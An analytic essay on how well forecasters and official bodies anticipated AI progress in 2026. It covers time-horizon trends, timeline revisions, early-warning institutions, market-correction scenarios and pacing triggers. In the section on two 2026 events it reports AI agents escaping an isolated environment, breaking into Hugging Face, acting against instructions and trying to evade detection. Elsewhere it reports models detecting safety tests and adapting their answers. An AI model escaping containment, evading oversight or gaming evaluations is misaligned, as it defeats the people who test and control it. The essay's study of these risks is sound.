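Forecasters who extrapolate must decide which part of the past to use, because growth has recently become faster. METR (2026) found that the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, both with its previous set of 170 tasks and with the enlarged set of 228 tasks it adopted in January 2026. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), written in the summer of 2025, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

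Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and could not keep increasing its share. But in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The forecast also allows for the slowdown to come in 2027.

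*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares a forecast based on the long-run trend with one adjusted by judgment. In January 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and raised the forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40.

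In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected the year to end above 100 hours. The January adjustment had been in the right direction but too small. Extrapolating at Greenblatt's doubling time for 2025 would have given about 38 hours. METR's staff were also cautious. In an informal poll, about a dozen of them gave an average chance of 29% that the 32-hour mark would be passed by the end of 2026.

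The expert panel seems to have assumed even slower progress. In the survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, given a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

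A time horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, and to about 6.4 hours if it doubled every four. The panelists may not have calculated this way, but their answers fit the older, seven-month pace. The median expert also gave even odds that the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours to eight in four years would mean a doubling time of more than three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

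These forecasts can't yet be given a final score, even with METR's November update. Kinniment and colleagues report 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but they used a new set of harder tasks. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was for the old set, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The panel forecast 80% time horizons, which the 50% results don't directly test.

METR (2026) warned in March that its task set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that its time-horizon estimates are often off by a factor of two in either direction. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data lower the 50% time horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% time horizon by up to 100%, which could increase May's 80% figure from 3.1 hours to about six.

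METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

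The same proportional increase in time horizon isn't equally hard at every length, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### What trend forecasts leave out

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has also risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that it had been rising about 14 points a year for two years. On November 11, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Five points is about four months of growth at the earlier rate.

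A forecast can predict the index well without predicting useful work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. METR found a similar gap in November. Its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can most easily train models by reward on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as code and mathematics.

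Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times the time horizon OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times Google's. If real work merely lags behind benchmarks, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months at the current pace of growth. Naam reports that the gap is widening. If so, the benchmark trend will become a worse guide to real work each year.

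Forecasters who cover many subjects also find that AI progresses unevenly. In January 2026 Cotra chose ten tasks for AI, giving five about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and five harder ones about a 20% chance. Those odds implied that AI would do about five of the ten by the end of the year. By mid-August it had done about four, counting two doubtful cases, according to a follow-up on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI could beat a Pokémon game and get a perfect olympiad score, but it was still far from being able to plan a wedding. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecast, while the organizing and video tasks were roughly on schedule.

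### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project has changed its forecasts several times since. The table separates two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world.

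| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors), without a deliberate slowdown |

At first, forecasters moved their dates later because AI progress in 2025 fell behind the scenario. The scenario's curve put the 80% time horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025, but the best measured figure was only 1.5 hours even in April 2026. Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments for a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours that month. The sudden jump some people expected that year did not happen, and the recent trend was a better guide.

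Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because new models had kept up the fast pace and METR's larger task set showed faster recent growth. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier, a third of the total shift. A revised forecast can reflect a new opinion about what the milestone requires, as well as new evidence about AI.

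The largest revision came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Their most aggressive model forecast, less than three months old, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

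These forecasters already expected faster progress than almost anyone else, so the surprise is striking. But they were comparing a forecast with an estimate, not a measured outcome. If 80% of the speed-up is treated as an exponent (2^0.8 is about 1.7), the low end of METR's range implies a factor of only about 1.2.

Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between the second half of 2027 and the middle of 2028. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent because most draw on recent data from one company. METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

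The group has now moved its dates earlier three times in a row, counting a slight change in the summer. Nordhaus took runs like this in economic forecasts as a sign that forecasters absorb news too slowly. Three revisions would all go the same way by chance about a quarter of the time, so this run is weak evidence that the group is too slow to absorb news.

The expert panel is far from agreement. In spring 2026, the median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Panelists had raised their estimates of AI's impact only slightly since the previous summer. The scored forecasts don't settle this dispute, because forecasters' near-term accuracy has so far had little connection to their long-run beliefs.

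### Steady growth and real breaks

Fast growth can surprise people even when the trend hasn't changed. A quantity that doubles every four months follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a forecaster surprised by the next point on that line has misread the trend. A break in the trend is a change in the line's slope, which is different from a one-off jump after which the old slope returns.

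A change in trend takes time to detect. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, then seven months later the time horizon is about 1.7 times what the old trend implied, which is within METR's usual error of a factor of two. After 14 months, it is 2.8 times what the old trend implied. Measuring several models would reveal the change sooner than measuring one.

| Surprise | Most likely explanation |
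|---|---|
| Benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament | Fast growth. Scores with a ceiling tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly, so they have no simple slope to break. |
| Lab revenue in 2025 | Mostly steady growth, hidden by adding up companies that grew at different rates |
| Time horizons in 2024 and 2025 | A real break |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | Probably a result of the same break |
| Time horizons in 2026 | Steady growth at the new, faster pace |
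| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | Unclear. Steady growth can produce a sudden event when it crosses a threshold. |
| Anthropic's faster progress in autumn 2026 | Possibly a second break |

The break around 2024 has the best evidence. Epoch AI studied four capability measures, including its own index, and found a clear acceleration at about the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up in other areas. Fithian's result makes the break in time horizons more convincing, because models passed through the easy range of 2 to 30 minutes in roughly 2023 and 2024, and their time horizons then grew even faster in the harder range above it.

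Most forecasts for 2026 were too low because forecasters kept using the trend from before the break. Cotra adjusted only partially, and the panel's median forecast implies almost no adjustment. This resembles the regime shifts Hendry and Mizon studied in economic data, where a model fitted to all past data keeps predicting a return to the old behavior. A forecaster who used only the latest two years of data would have done better in 2026, but would be slower to notice a return to normal growth.

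The possible second break is harder to judge because Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the underlying data. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models, which shows a recent trend of 29 points a year. The larger Mythos models account for a substantial jump, but even after allowing for it, dprkay found that a line about 1.6 times as steep as before fitted the data well. METR had also rejected the idea that the whole change was a jump. The next few models should help distinguish the two explanations, because gains would return to their earlier pace after a one-off jump but stay near 29 points a year if the slope has changed.

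## Whether official bodies could give early warning about AI

Research groups, survey panels and individual writers made most of the AI forecasts described above. Governments are better placed to act on a warning because they can order companies to test models and banks to strengthen their defenses. Governments and international organizations now publish many documents about AI, but most describe what AI can already do. Few give a probability and a time horizon, so researchers can't yet calculate a hit rate for them.

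### What official bodies publish and test

| Body | Main work on AI | How often | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews published evidence and sketches possible paths to 2030 | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 | None of its own |
| UN scientific panel | Reviews published evidence | Yearly, with briefs in between | None of its own |
| IMF and OECD | Forecast the economy and put AI shocks in alternative scenarios | Several times a year | None |
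| British and US testing institutes | Measure what models can do | When they test a model | Some, by agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office | Enforces rules on developers | Continuously | Can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Forecasts AI's effect on hacking, in words | Occasionally | Not public |

Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write the International AI Safety Report. A panel representing 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advises them, according to the report's *Second Key Update* (2025), but neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. The 2026 edition, published on February 3, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as all plausible. It does not choose a baseline, so governments can learn from it that a break is possible but not whether to expect one.

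A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this as their reason for publishing the first interim update in 2025. The second followed that November, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models can handle, roughly triple in six months. Even if a yearly report were fully current when published, a minister reading it six months later would be reading about models with time horizons about a third as long as those of the newest models.

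The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The warning has no date or probability, so no later event could show that it was a false alarm. The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to act but may not get clear evidence until it is too late. The panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

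Bengio also helped introduce the UN panel's report, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. Both reviews involve him and draw on much the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. The same was true when the IMF and private forecasters agreed on growth.

The testing institutes come closer to early warning, because they can examine a model before its public release. Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both have agreements with leading developers. These agreements began as voluntary, so companies had a say in what the institutes saw and when.

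*AI safety*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, reports that the British institute has warned policymakers that monitoring is advancing too slowly to keep up with the models. The site also reports that OpenAI's models have passed what is reputedly the hardest British cybersecurity test. The test can therefore no longer measure further gains in their hacking ability.

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models in the summer of 2026 but did not publish it. Secrecy can make sense, since developers could train models to pass a published test, and some tests describe how to carry out an attack. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the warnings were right. The Early Warning Exercise that the IMF runs with the Financial Stability Board has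 the same weakness.

The EU relies on a law, the AI Act, under which a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents and evaluate the model. The threshold therefore triggers a required action, but it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. The Act also mostly excludes models that a company uses only internally.

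Few public intelligence assessments of AI are precise enough to score. One that comes close is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), by the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The centre judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would still have to take part. On the scale British agencies use, "unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance.

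### Notice before two events in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a preview of its Mythos model because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), published two months earlier, noted that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, respondents underestimated progress on a hacking benchmark more than on any other. An official who took these public signs seriously and extended the trend would have expected Mythos's level of skill in about November. The official would have warned of the right danger but been wrong about the timing by seven months, which is a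 large error for a bank deciding when to replace old software.

The specific warning came from Anthropic, which gave the preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. The selected organizations had about two months' notice because Anthropic chose to warn them before the general launch.

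The July event gave less warning. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hiscott and colleagues report that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from internal environments. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the agents had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection.

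Official reviewers had described some of the weaknesses involved. The February report warned that models were learning to tell a safety evaluation from real use, which makes tests less reliable, and the UN panel published its warning about safeguards in the same month as the attack. These warnings count as anticipation by the loose test in the British Academy's letter to the Queen, but not by a strict test, because neither included a forecast of when a serious incident would happen. The agents were working inside a company, so tests of released models could not have caught the problem.

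The British cyber assessment is harder to score because honest judges could disagree about whether the event it described occurred. The assessment was about human attackers using AI, and the July agents were not working for attackers. Reviewers of the 2007 estimate on Iraq had the same difficulty with the term "major driver". If the July attack does count as a fully automated, advanced attack, then an event occurred that analysts had given about a 30% chance, which adds 0.49 to the sum of squared errors. One such result is compatible with good calibration.

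Official bodies gave no dated warning before either event. With only two events, the 95% confidence interval for the bodies' underlying hit rate is 0% to 84%, so this record is almost no guide to how well they will do in future. Both events are also on the list because they surprised people, which means the list leaves out any danger that testers caught early and a developer quietly fixed.

### The warnings of an AI market correction

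The IMF's and the OECD's clearest warnings about AI concern the stock market. Investors have bid up the shares of AI companies because they expect very large profits, and the companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers. If the profits disappoint, share prices could fall sharply, and investment could fall with them.

Both institutions have kept this possibility out of their baselines. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), from January, refers to an October 2025 scenario in which AI shares fall moderately and financial conditions tighten. It also gives an upside case in which AI raises productivity early and adds 0.3% to world activity. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) lists a reassessment of AI profits among several risks, and notes that competition could squeeze profit margins even if the technology raises productivity. The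 IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes the risks as more balanced but still includes a repricing of financial markets among them.

The IMF's October baseline assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year but warns*. It forecast that world growth would rise from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts its scenarios in a separate box on risks, and the scenario with its own table of results concerns commodities and bonds. Two days after the forecast came out, the IMF's managing director described a severe case in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026). She wrote that a correction could cascade through AI companies that invest in and buy from one another, and that "the losses could spread around the world."

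The OECD followed on December 4. Its baseline forecast is world growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Its scenario combines persistently high energy prices with a fall in share prices. This would reduce world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (2026). Feng's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, stressed that the scenario was not the baseline. Feng also reports a scenario from Bloomberg analyst Ana Galvao.

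| Scenario | Assumed shock | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter financial conditions | Growth 0.4% lower than the baseline |
| OECD, December 2026 | High energy prices, a further fall in world share prices, higher risk premiums | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | 20% fall in US shares, wider credit spreads, a pause in data-center building | Output 1.3% lower in the first year, with US growth close to zero |

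The scenarios assume different shocks, and the OECD's figure combines energy and share prices, so it doesn't show the effect of an AI correction alone. Even in the OECD's bleak case, the world economy would grow by about 2.6% in 2027. A scenario can identify the right danger but badly understate the damage, as the Federal Reserve staff's did in December 2006. IMF staff acknowledged that their scenario has the same weakness, and said losses would be larger if the market fell further and investment collapsed.

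Strong growth figures offer little reassurance, because the AI boom is helping to produce them. The OECD raised its forecast for 2026 by 0.3 points partly because of AI investment and the trade it brings. Economies also tend to look healthy in Greenwood and colleagues' red zone, where credit and share prices are both rising fast. There are some signs of this now. Georgieva reports that the largest cloud companies' share of investment-grade bond issues has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years. But the red zone depends on a country's total business credit, so heavy borrowing by a few companies may not put the United States in it.

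The OECD describes two ways in which falling share prices could have wider effects. Fast progress in chips may make data centers obsolete before they have paid for themselves, which would weaken companies that borrowed against them. Disappointed investors would also make new data centers more expensive to finance, leaving developers with less computing power than they had planned. This second effect matters for every forecast that extends a trend in AI capability, because a financial turning point could break the trend, and a forecaster who watched only test scores would not anticipate it.

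The IMF has mentioned this danger in five publications since October 2025 without giving a date or a probability. People will remember these warnings as foresight if a crash comes in 2027, but won't count them as false alarms if none does. After 2008, Federal Reserve staff repeatedly said that growth might disappoint, and those statements were hard to use for the same reason.

The OECD has also begun to estimate the cost of AI failures. In its models of the United States, a serious event such as an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure costs between $11 billion and $85 billion. That is roughly 0.04% to 0.3% of a year's US output, far less than a recession costs. The estimate covers direct losses. Evidence from banking suggests that a cyberattack can lead depositors to withdraw money and banks to lend less, but the OECD considers it an open question whether an AI incident would do the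 same. The OECD's analysis was written after the incidents of 2026, so it is useful for estimating damage but is not evidence that the OECD can anticipate such incidents.

### How far the older record applies

The market correction is an economic event, so the record of economic forecasters applies to it directly. An abrupt change in what AI can do differs from a market correction in several ways.

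| | Recessions and banking crises | Wars and revolutions | Abrupt change in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Regular statistics, often revised later | Fragments, some deliberately misleading | Test scores that soon reach their ceiling |
| Past cases | Dozens to hundreds | Few that anyone has scored | A handful |
| Speed | Months | Days to months | Sometimes a single new model |
| Who has the information | Mostly governments and banks | Often an opponent | Mostly the developers |
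| Cost of a false alarm | Lost growth, or a bank run | Wasted mobilization, lost trust | Delayed models, lost trust |
| Direct test beforehand | No | Rarely | Yes, for many abilities |

Direct testing is the main reason to expect official bodies to do better on AI. Economists can't observe a recession before it begins, but evaluators can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds. This is closer to judging the current quarter than to forecasting the next year, and economic forecasters are good at the current quarter. The result still gives early warning of harm, because a capability takes time to spread:

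notice = time from test to release + time from release until models without safeguards catch up

If an institute tests a model one month before release, and freely downloadable models match it six months after release, governments have seven months to prepare for criminals who use its abilities, even without a forecast. If the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model, as it did in July, governments get no warning unless testers get access before that use begins.

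Officials' access to unreleased models is the weak point. In November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. An official who sees only released models therefore has outdated information about what AI can already do. The IMF had a similar handicap before 2008, when the US authorities would not let it examine the country's financial system. Developers also have a reason to be careful about what they hand over, since a bad result could delay a product.

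Test results can also understate a model's abilities. Besides the warning in the February report, OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If a model may have detected a test, failing it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Economic forecasters have no experience of this problem, because measuring an economy doesn't change how fast it grows. Intelligence analysts do, because opponents hide things from them, as Moscow hid its missiles in Cuba.

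Even a perfect test of AI's abilities would leave its economic effects uncertain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the median person in every group expected economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Official and private baselines were about 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. Respondents' reasons for caution included slow adoption and an aging population.

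The same people also forecast what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. In that case, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. An early and accurate warning about capability would therefore settle only the smaller part of their disagreement.

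A baseline can hide such a scenario almost entirely. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of rapid progress with 3.5% growth, and expects 2.25% otherwise:

0.2 × 3.5% + 0.8 × 2.25% = 2.5%

A baseline forecast of 2.5% looks like a mild improvement on the past, even if the forecaster sees a 20% chance of a regime shift. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the probability of each scenario and the outcome within it. The IMF and the OECD publish outcomes without these probabilities. The IMF has at least practiced with such scenarios. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi 2026) draws lessons from a scenario-planning workshop that the economist Anton Korinek helped organize. Such an exercise can prepare officials for a shock, but it doesn't tell them how likely one is.

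### Forecasts, resilience and triggers

People who expect abrupt change argue that governments should act on forecasts now, because the time to respond is shrinking. If AI speeds up AI research, each jump may come sooner after the last, and official statistics will describe a stage that has already passed. Bengio told the Security Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. The past two years give this view some support, since most forecasts of AI capability for 2026 were too low. They give less support to its predicted dates, which the AI Futures Project moved later and then earlier within about a year.

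The main evidence for an approaching break is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Outsiders can't check it, because the company has most of the data. A government could test the claim by requiring developers to report such figures, and it wouldn't have to accept anyone's date for superhuman AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, prefer preparation to prediction. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organizations will limit how fast AI has effects, because they change slowly. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense and want governments to reform institutions. Some of the IMF's advice also concerns preparation. Georgieva recommends stress tests of banks' cyber defenses and plans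 to keep critical services running, which would help whenever an attack came.

Forecasts that give a date have a poor record, and Ukraine responded late even to an accurate American warning of invasion. Both are strong arguments for resilience, because measures already in place don't depend on anyone believing a warning in time. The OECD's figures also support the view that AI's economic effects will take time, since fewer than 10% of people use AI intensively at work every day and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganized around it.

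Hacking doesn't fit that argument as well. A criminal can use a capable model without retraining staff or changing management, and in July the agents did harm before anyone had adopted them. When attackers can use a new ability at once and defenders need months to repair their systems, slow organizational change adds to the danger. Resilience also requires some forecasting, because a government that can't tell which abilities are coming soonest doesn't know whether to spend on software, power grids or laboratories.

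Agreed triggers are meant to avoid both problems. Governments and developers decide in advance what they will do when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, so nobody has to predict the date or win an argument during a crisis. Linford reported in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (December 1, 2026) that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by about six weeks. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve later ones. OpenAI and Britain's prime minister then joined the calls to pace development.

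The phrase "significantly more capable" would be hard to turn into a rule. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days, which is within METR's usual error of a factor of two. A regulator using time horizons alone could not be sure that a model had met the threshold and its predecessor had not. Tests of a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into a protected network unaided, would give a clearer answer, and 90 days is long enough to run them.

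False alarms about AI are tolerable if delaying a model does little harm. Suppose one new model in 20 has a dangerous ability, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 100 models, the test would flag 14 on average, of which 4.5 would be dangerous. Delaying all 14 is still worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than about twice as much harm as delaying a safe one. A government that believes in catastrophic risk would accept far more false alarms for each dangerous model caught. Developers in a race may disagree, because delaying one company helps its rivals, and a rule that binds only American companies helps foreign ones.

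The credit gap already serves as a trigger in bank regulation. It can signal a crisis several years ahead, but it has also given false alarms. It works tolerably well because the response is gradual and regulators can use judgment. A trigger that halted AI work entirely would need to be more accurate than the credit gap, and its designers have far fewer past cases to use in setting the threshold.
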